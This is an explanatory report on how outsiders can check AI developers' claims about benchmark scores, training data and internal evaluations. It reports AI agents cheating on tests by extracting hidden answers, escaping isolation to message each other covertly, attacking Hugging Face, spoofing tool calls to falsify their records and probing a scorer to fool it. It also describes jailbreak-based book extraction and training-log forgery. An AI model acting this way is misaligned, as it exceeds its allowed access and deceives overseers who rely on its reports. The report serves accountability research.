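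The 99.9% score spread widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison without a caveat. The improvement on the standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was still very large.

ARC Prize told The Decoder in July that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now reports results from both a standard harness and an adapted one, which is the better policy. The standard harness lets readers compare models under the same conditions, while the adapted one is closer to what customers get from OpenAI's own products. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually the relevant one, since an attacker can choose the harness. A developer that wants to show its model lacks such an ability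 therefore has less reason to look for a good harness than a developer that wants to advertise its model.

An outsider can copy both harnesses, because ARC Prize publishes its testing code, but can't get the semi-private games. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation reports the best scores only on semi-private and private questions, to reduce the risk that developers have trained on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy but harder to reproduce. Money is another obstacle, as each of ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000.

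### One set of attempts, three scores

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the grading rule alone changed one result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of human work, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

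METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Someone who repeated the test with METR's grading rule might still get a different answer. METR believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. A human reviewer also has to decide which successes count. OpenAI notes that such a review cut the estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6.

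METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but using OpenAI's scores is not the same as independently reproducing them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR publishes the analysis code and raw data for its time horizons, so outsiders can at least check the arithmetic.

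### Scores for dangerous capabilities

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are the hardest to rerun, because developers often run them on helpful-only models, which lack the usual refusal training, and keep the questions private. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. A customer trying to check the underlying scores would be testing a model that refuses many of the relevant questions.

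Suppose a helpful-only model gets 60% of a biology test right. The public version refuses half of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right, so it scores 30%. A tester could recover the 60% in this example by leaving out the refusals, but only because the refused questions were as hard as the others. If the model mostly refuses advanced questions, the corrected score will be too high.

An outsider's low score on the public model is weak evidence against a developer's higher score, but an outsider's high score can be much stronger evidence against a developer's lower one. If a developer reports that even its helpful-only model got 40%, and an outsider gets 60% from the public version on the same questions, the developer probably didn't try hard enough to bring out the model's ability.

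Outsiders seldom have the questions the developer used. Developers have good reasons to withhold them, since publishing them would let future models train on the answers, and some questions could help an attacker. Outsiders can write their own test, but if their score differs from the developer's, that may mean only that their questions were easier or harder.

Selected evaluators can get more access than the API provides. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its safeguards. Even with such access, an evaluator may not address the developer's specific claim. OpenAI's system card says that none of the three models reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR said only that Sol doesn't meet the next threshold up, Critical, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim but doesn't confirm it.

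### The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published what they found. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models to keep those safeguards from interfering with the tests.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most of its simulated scenarios, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. With that many refusals, the error rate depends heavily on whether refused questions are included in the total. If a model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the other 30 wrong, its error rate is 10% of all questions or 33% of those it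 answered.

Both companies used their own internal tests rather than trying to reproduce each other's published scores. This let them check whether a model's good record depended on tests that its own developer had chosen. A rival is well placed to do this because it has the staff, computing power and unpublished tests, but it also has a commercial interest in the result and less practice at getting the best out of the other company's model. OpenAI cautioned that the results weren't an exact comparison, because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own much better.

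### Checking which model answers

A rerun is worthless if the endpoint, the address to which the tester sends requests, serves a different model from the one named. This is a real risk with resellers, who can charge for an expensive model and pass requests to a cheap one. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, describe a statistical fingerprint that detects such swaps from text alone:

1. The auditor asks the developer's official API for obscure numerical facts.
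2. The auditor keeps the questions that the model answers the same way every time, including those it always gets wrong.
3. A second round of questions shows how often the official model departs from its own earlier answers.
4. The auditor sends the questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches.

If *p₀* is a cautious upper estimate of the official model's mismatch rate, the auditor calculates the probability that *n* answers would contain at least *k* mismatches by chance:

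P(*X* ≥ *k*), where *X* ~ Binomial(*n*, *p₀*)

If *p₀* is 10%, for example, an honest reseller would produce 25 or more mismatches in 100 answers less than once in 70,000 audits. Repeated wrong answers are especially useful, because two different models are unlikely to make the same odd mistake.

In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, Fang and colleagues caught all 155 substitutions that used a model from the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 controls with no substitution. They then audited 28 reseller endpoints and found 7 that didn't match the official model. Once the model's fingerprint exists, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

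A matching fingerprint doesn't establish that an evaluation ran under the same conditions. The researchers designed the fingerprint to ignore differences in system prompts and sampling settings so that it wouldn't flag honest resellers, but these differences can change an evaluation score. A mismatch is also hard to interpret. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that text alone can't prove which part of a service changed or whether the change was deliberate. A provider that recognises the audit questions can also send only those to the genuine model.

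The method has a more basic limit when the developer is under suspicion. Wu and colleagues assume an authentic reference from a source that doesn't collude with the provider. For an open model, an auditor can create one by running the published weights. For Claude or GPT, the only original reference is the developer's own service, and comparing that service with itself can't show that it runs the model described in the system card. An outsider can fingerprint the model on launch day and again later, which may reveal that it has changed since launch, but not whether the launch model was the one the developer had evaluated.

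### Retired models

Outsiders also lose the ability to re-run evaluations when a developer withdraws old models. OpenAI is scheduled to remove the original versions of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 pro, o3 and o3-pro from its API on 11 December 2026. It recommends versions of GPT-5.6 as replacements. These may suit customers maintaining a product, but researchers can't use them to check GPT-5's published scores.

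OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. Safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team after a shutdown. OpenAI also scheduled its own evaluation platform to close on 30 November, so researchers who had built tests there had to move them elsewhere.

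Nobody can now repeat the 2025 exchange in full through OpenAI's API, because o4-mini has passed its shutdown date. OpenAI is due to shut down o3 on 11 December. Microsoft sets its own dates for the OpenAI models it hosts, so some may remain available there longer.

After a model is no longer available, outsiders can still regrade saved transcripts, which is enough to settle some disputes about cheating or partial answers. They can't use transcripts to find out how the model would have done with a better harness. OpenAI raised that question about GPT-5.6 Sol within three weeks of the model's release, and could answer it by running the model again.

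## Claims about what a model was trained on

A tester can reproduce a benchmark score exactly and still learn little about the model's ability, because the questions may have been in its training data. Some claims about training data are that something was included, such as a novelist's claim that a company trained on their book, while others are that something was left out, such as a developer's claim that it used no customer conversations, no test questions or no documents about weapons.

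A long passage reproduced in a model's output can prove that the text was in its training data. Proving that a text was excluded is much harder, because a frontier model trains on trillions of tokens and can recite only a small part of them. Developers' safety claims about their data are mostly claims that something was excluded, so outsiders have a fair chance of refuting them but hardly any chance of confirming them.

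### Extracting memorised text

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models of 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly, and then kept asking for more. They supplied no further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak. The researchers then calculated

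recall = words in matching passages / words in the book

They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words that came in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got these results:

| Model | Jailbreak | Recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
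| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract, and most of their attempts on books in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text.

A long match proves that a passage was in the training data because coincidence is so unlikely. At the probability of 0.3 per token used earlier for new prose, the chance of a model producing a given 100-word passage (roughly 130 tokens) without having seen it is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Trying 10,000 prompts raises that to only 10⁻⁶⁴. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the chance of a false match as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of continuations that would have been equally plausible.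 The proof holds only if the passage did not come from the prompt or a search tool.

When the evidence that a model was trained on a popular book is weak, a developer can reasonably reply that people quote and discuss the book all over the web. Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that it could have learned to do so from Wikipedia. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote thousands of words with the right characters and events but no long passage matching the book, so they counted none of it as extracted text.

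Scattered quotations are a poor explanation for 9,000 nearly verbatim words in a row, let alone 95.8% of a novel, but a complete pirated copy on some website would explain both. Extraction therefore proves that the text was in the training data, but not where the developer got it or whether the developer knew it was there. It proves this only for the passages recovered. Ahmed and colleagues make the claim for a whole book in only four cases, all involving Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

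A failed extraction proves very little about whether a model was trained on a book. Extraction failed at the first step for all four models with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3, a pirated collection that has circulated among AI developers since 2020. It also failed with *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which was published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. The test therefore gave the same result for a book the models may well have trained on and one they almost certainly hadn't. The result also depends on how persistent the researchers are. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of each book, but the researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals.

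### Membership inference

Most training text leaves weaker traces than recitation, and membership inference looks for them. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) found that classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable to such attacks.

The tester first gives the text a score. The usual one is the loss, which is the average of the negative log probabilities of the text's *n* tokens:

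ℓ(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σₜ log P(*xₜ* | *x*₁ … *xₜ*₋₁)

A low loss means that the model finds the text predictable. The tester then picks a threshold τ and concludes that the model trained on the text if ℓ(*x*) < τ. Some texts are predictable anyway, such as a standard software licence, so the result means little without the false-positive rate. If *f₀* is a model trained in the same way but without *x*, that rate is

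FPR = P(ℓ(*f₀*, *x*) < τ)

where the probability covers the randomness of training. To measure it, a tester would have to train many copies of *f₀*. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the developer's methods, and couldn't afford the training runs anyway. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that membership inference can't prove that a commercial model trained on a particular text. Claims about missing knowledge run into the same obstacle.

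Researchers have tried to estimate the false-positive rate by testing the one model they have on other texts that it can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues use an example to show how wrong this estimate can be. Suppose that half of all models that never trained on *x* would still predict it very well, but that no model predicts any other unseen text well. Tests on the other texts would then give an estimated false-positive rate of 0, when the true rate for *x* is 50%.

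Suitable comparison texts are also hard to choose. Articles published after the model's cutoff date are certainly unseen, but they mention new events and people, so they would be harder to predict than older articles even if the model had trained on neither. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but works only for text from a narrow period. The developer may also have last collected text from the articles' website a year earlier, in which case the model would have trained on neither set.

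Even if a model assigns a higher probability to a published text than to its unpublished drafts, this doesn't prove that the model was trained on the text, because other websites repeat details from the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, but on no page of the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne".

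Even a test that detects real traces of training data may point to the wrong document. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference tests often flag texts or images that only resemble something in the training data. A company accused of using a particular file could show a court how often the auditor's test makes this mistake. The mistake matters less when an auditor wants to know whether the model trained on a certain kind of material, such as virology protocols, because a near copy would be just as relevant.

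Authors can run a better test if they prepare for it before publishing. A newspaper, for example, could pick one of 1,000 meaningless strings at random and hide it in an article's page code. Later, it would rank all 1,000 strings by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the hidden string, that string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being among the 10 with the lowest loss. This gives the test an exact false-positive rate without a comparison model. The string has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

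A publisher can also watermark its text by using a secret key to favour certain words slightly. A model trained on enough of this text learns the same bias. According to Zhang and colleagues, testers can detect it with high confidence even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but 5% of a frontier model's training data is far more than one publisher could supply. Neither method helps with a book that is already published. A developer that strips hidden code from web pages would also remove the planted string, perhaps unintentionally.

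### Benchmark questions in the training data

The order of questions in a public benchmark can serve as a planted string that nobody had to plant. Most benchmarks are lists in which the order has no meaning, so a model that never trained on the file should have no preference for the published order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test:

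1. Join the questions in their published order and have the model score the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions and score the text again, *m* times in all.
3. Count the shuffled versions, *b*, that the model finds more probable than the published one.
4. Calculate *p* = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

If none of 99 shuffled versions beats the published order, *p* is 0.01, so an uncontaminated model would produce this result only 1% of the time. Because stronger evidence would need many more shuffles, the researchers also cut the benchmark into about 50 blocks, compared each block's published order with the average of its shuffles, and combined the differences in a standard statistical test.

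The researchers checked the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. It gave overwhelming evidence for every test set that appeared at least ten times. It detected some that appeared two to four times, but couldn't reliably detect a single copy. The researchers then tested four open models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest result was *p* = 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. In about 30 tests, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time, and the researchers advise caution.

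*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several of them in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Such results are reliable only if the questions are in arbitrary order. If a benchmark groups its questions by passage, each question helps to predict the next, and even a model that has never seen the file will assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues recommend that authors shuffle their benchmarks before release and say that they have done so.

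Testers can run the test without the weights, but they need the log probability of text they supply, which ordinary customers can't get from the leading closed models. The test also detects only copies of the benchmark file itself. A model trained on the exam papers from which the benchmark was compiled, or on a discussion of the answers, may not assign a higher probability to the file's original order. A developer that deliberately trained on the questions could also escape detection by shuffling them first.

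### Different data, same weights

An outsider with the full weights could run all these tests with exact probabilities and no filters. They could find more of what the model had memorised but still couldn't confirm that a text was absent from the training data, because training doesn't leave a unique record of the data in the weights.

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of *b* examples, computes the gradient of the loss for each and moves the weights *w* by the average:

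*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η × (1/*b*) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *xᵢ*)

where η is the learning rate. Only the average affects the weights. For a single weight, two examples with gradients of 1 and 3 have the same effect as two with gradients of 0 and 4. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, built an attack on this fact, which they call forging.

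Suppose a developer has trained a model on a customer's medical record and wants to deny it. The developer has a log of the batches and checkpoints from the training run. For every batch that contains the record, it draws many alternative batches from the rest of its data and picks the one whose average gradient is closest to the original's. It then replaces the original batch in the log with that one and leaves the checkpoints unchanged. An inspector who re-runs the step with the substitute batch gets almost the same checkpoint as the logged one. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers how a model's owner might answer an accusation based on membership inference, and a forged log would be one way to do it.

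Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify from the weights alone that a model wasn't trained on certain data, and that a plausible training log isn't enough either. In the simplest case, two customers supply the same document, and the weights come out the same whichever copy the developer uses.

The strongest reply, *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023), gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same training step. An inspector can check these conditions quickly on a real checkpoint. Every checkpoint the team sampled met them, including ones that would have counted as forgeable under the earlier method. The two papers disagree because Thudi and colleagues accept a small error at each step, while Baluta's team accepts none. Baluta's team reports that small errors grow during training until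 the final models differ noticeably. Baluta has presented the test as a way for courts to settle copyright disputes over training data.

Requiring a re-run to reproduce the original results without any error is often impractical. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and an honest re-run on other hardware will rarely match exactly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this noise and found that the errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. An inspector who set the tolerance at the level of the noise would therefore catch them.

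The result is encouraging, but the noise experiments used only two models, with about 62,000 and 5.75 million parameters, that classified small images. A frontier run on thousands of chips may be noisier, which would make forgery easier. Attacks may also improve, since existing ones only search through real examples. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many invented batches can give exactly the same gradient in some simple networks, but most contain impossible values, such as pixels brighter than white. They suspect, but haven't proved, that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible. A forger also has options that the original attack didn't use. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) allows the forger to replace either the unwanted example or the whole batch, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) points out that the new batch needn't be the same size.

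Baluta's result makes an honest training log more convincing, but it doesn't help someone who has only the final weights. To test whether particular data produced a particular training step, an inspector needs the data and the checkpoints from before and after that step. So even outsiders who have the weights can't verify a claim that certain data was excluded from training unless they also have records from the training run and a way to check them.

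### Training transcripts

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose such a check. The developer gives a trusted verifier a training transcript, which consists of the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. Re-running everything would cost as much as training the model, so the verifier uses cheaper tests first:

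1. The developer computes a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole dataset before training. This hash, combined with a random number, determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The verifier recomputes both.
2. The verifier measures how well each checkpoint predicts a small sample of the data that supposedly came just before it. Models remember recent examples best, so a checkpoint that shows no such effect is probably fake.
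3. The verifier looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints.
4. The verifier re-runs a few stretches of training, some chosen at random and some because they look suspicious, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The first test guards against forgery. If the developer later swaps even one example, the hash changes, and so does the order of all the data. The saved checkpoints then no longer match the new order. The developer also can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the data before it knows the weights.

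The researchers tried the checks on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The new tests used a 1% sample of the data and took 1.3% as much compute as the training, not counting any re-runs. They detected transcripts that joined two separate runs and transcripts with invented intermediate checkpoints.

Undeclared data is the hardest case and the most relevant to exclusion claims. The memory test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. In one experiment, researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in a single stretch of training. The change in the weights during that stretch was suspiciously large, and a re-run confirmed that the declared data couldn't account for it.

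A smaller addition might not stand out, in which case the verifier would catch it only by happening to re-run a stretch that contains it. If the run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier re-runs 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one with hidden data is 88% if 100 stretches contain it, but only 2% if one does. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which may involve very little data. The method is better suited to checking a claim like "we didn't train on a large collection of virology papers" than "we didn't train on this paper".

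The method has other gaps that matter for current models. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, because the model produces that data during training and the developer can't set it in advance. Excluded material could also enter through text written by another model that had trained on it, even if the transcript is accurate. The verifier needs suitable hardware and permission to see the data and weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Records made by the training hardware might reduce how much the company has to trust the verifier.

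### What developers disclose

No developer of a leading closed model publishes anything close to a full record of its training data. The main legal requirement is in the EU's AI Act, which has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, with extra time for older models. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, describe the kinds of licensed and other private data, and state whether they used data from their own customers or text generated by other models. For data collected from the web, large companies list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Developers report the size of their training data only in broad ranges.

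If a publisher's domain is on the list, the company has admitted that the domain is in its training data. This is stronger evidence than any test of the model could provide, and the publisher gets it for free. A publisher can infer little from its absence, because the list omits the other 90% of domains. The list also doesn't identify individual works, and under the Act, the EU's AI Office should monitor whether companies publish a summary without checking the data work by work. The answer about customer data does claim that data was excluded, and a false claim would carry legal risk, but readers still have to take it on trust.

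AI companies voluntarily disclose limited information about their training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score AI companies on how much they reveal, published its third edition in December 2025. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may be due to new questions and companies added to the index. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies revealed least. The scores measure how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are accurate, so a company could earn full marks for a detailed list of datasets that left one out.

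## Claims about how internal evaluations were conducted

A company can omit a test run from its safety report as easily as it can omit a dataset from a disclosure. When a system card reports a score of 44% on a test of dangerous knowledge, readers also have to trust the company's account of how it got that score. That account concerns events inside the company, so examining the model provides almost no evidence about whether it is true.

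### What readers have to take on trust

A typical safety report depends on most of the following claims, even if the company doesn't spell them out.

| Process claim | How an accurate score could still mislead |
|---|---|
| We tested the model that we released | The company tested an earlier checkpoint and then trained the model for another month |
| We tested it before deciding to release it | Staff were already using the model widely, or the company had fixed the launch date |
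| We tried hard to bring out its abilities | The team used a basic harness and stopped after two days |
| The graders were competent and impartial | The graders knew which score the company hoped for |
| We reported every valid run | The team discarded high-scoring runs as faulty and kept low-scoring ones with the same fault |
| We set the threshold in advance | The company changed the threshold after seeing the score |
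| A bad result would have stopped the release | Nobody with the power to delay the launch saw the result |

The last claim, that a bad result would have stopped the release, is the hardest to check because it is about something that didn't happen. Records of the release may show that someone had the authority to stop it, but not that they would have used it. A past release that the company delayed because of a bad result would be better evidence.

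Thresholds can change for good reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the company's policy changes since the previous report. To know whether a model stayed below the threshold, a reader therefore needs to know which version applied and when the company settled on the wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the document moderately reassuring, but only on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst of what it knew.

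### Same weights, different evaluations

Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards if a model solves at least 45 of 100 tasks in a weapons test, and the model's true success rate is 50%. An honest team that runs the test once and reports the result has about a 14% chance of reporting a score below 45. A selective team that runs it ten times and reports only the lowest score has about a 77% chance. Say both teams report 44.

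Running a model doesn't change its weights, so both teams finish with the same file. A customer who reruns the test through the API and gets a score of 50 can't refute the reported 44, because the gap is less than one standard error of the difference.

Someone with the weights could run the test thousands of times and establish that the true rate is 50%. A score below 45 is about 5.7 times as likely from the selective team as from the honest one, so it is a reason for suspicion, but bad luck remains a plausible explanation. Low scores on several different tests would be harder to explain by luck, but a weak harness or a strict grader could produce the same pattern even if no one dropped a run.

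The difference between the teams is nine missing runs, and the only evidence of them is in the company's records and its staff's memories.

### Records, plans and recollections

If a team ran an evaluation ten times and reported only one run, its computer logs would show all ten. But an inspector who asks for "the logs of the evaluation" may receive only the log of the reported run, so it is better to ask for a list of every job that loaded the checkpoint and compare it with the computing time used. Staff can also edit or delete logs. Signed records would make later edits detectable, but they would not reveal runs on machines that don't produce signed records.

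A company preregisters an evaluation by giving its plan to an outsider before testing starts. The plan would state the checkpoint, the harness, the number of runs, the grading rule and the score that would trigger action. If a team committed to one run and then did ten, the other nine would break the plan, but an outsider would learn of them only from the logs or a member of staff. A company can also preregister a weak test, write a plan vague enough to fit any result, or run the test privately before filing the plan. An honest team sometimes has to depart from its plan, for example when a bug ruins a run, and someone then has to judge whether the bug was real.

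Interviewers can ask the engineers who launched the evaluation runs how many there were. Separate interviews make it harder for staff to coordinate their answers, but they may misremember, know only their own part of the work, or worry about their jobs. The company may also choose who is interviewed.

Internal messages written before an inquiry are often more revealing than accounts given after it begins. A message such as "drop the high ones" would look damning, though it could refer to runs with a known error. Outsiders rarely see such messages without a court order or a regulator's demand, and staff who expect an inquiry can discuss awkward matters by phone.

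Evaluators can ask a company for written answers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI completed an "assurance checklist" for the evaluation of GPT-5, and METR used the answers as evidence that its test results weren't misleading. A specific written answer is useful because a leaked document could later contradict it. But whoever fills in the checklist may not know about unreported runs, and the company may face no penalty for a false answer.

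### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let outsiders examine many of these kinds of evidence after a serious incident in July 2026. It had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

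Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
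2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. All other questions were out of scope, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated.

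OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software store that agents later used to exchange messages. Checking this was outside the investigation's scope. METR's own analysis supported 13 July as the day the agents lost access to Hugging Face. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigators couldn't cover either.

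On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. This search could easily miss agents whose role looked different. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board during the incident. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts.

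METR then checked for missing transcripts by randomly sampling 100 messages from the message board and trying to trace each to the agent that had written it. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to test one record against another, but OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the board, so the check could not reveal an agent that someone had removed from both.

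The agents themselves had falsified some records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained spoofed tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. A company can therefore hand over its logs honestly and still give investigators a false record.

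The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no case of the model lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that the investigators would have noticed.

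The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an internal research model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, including the investigators. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't query it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't repeat the situation with one thing changed, for example by giving the same model only solvable tasks. According to The Decoder, METR had called in July for investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models, examine their training data, read transcripts and interview staff. In this case, the investigators got the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

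OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of METR's investigation. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR says it disclosed in the report any other removal that was important to the conclusions. It also admits that its need for good relations with companies, and its worry about discouraging them from inviting investigators, affected its drafting, but it stands by its findings.

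Even on these terms, the investigation corrected OpenAI's initial report that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the benchmark's secret codes, which counted as proof of success. They didn't simply submit them, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI never set up that check when it ran the benchmark, so an agent could have passed by cheating and nobody could have told from its score.

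The claims about OpenAI's own conduct rest mainly on its word. The company released its account on the same day, and the investigators hadn't seen it beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to missing or failing to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Companies have little reason to invent such an admission, so it is probably true, but it doesn't show that the list of missed signs is complete. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but OpenAI engaged those advisers itself.

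### Two versions of one risk report

METR's other investigation depended on comparing what Anthropic wrote publicly with what it wrote privately. In August 2026 the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The speed matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research acceleration, and faster research leaves less time to prepare for more dangerous models.

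METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

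The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97, which is below 2, but it left out how uncertain the company was. If the true value were normally distributed around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the chance that it exceeded 2 would be 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but hardly enough for readers to ignore it.

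METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No test of a public model could have exposed the gap between the two versions, because an outsider had to read both.

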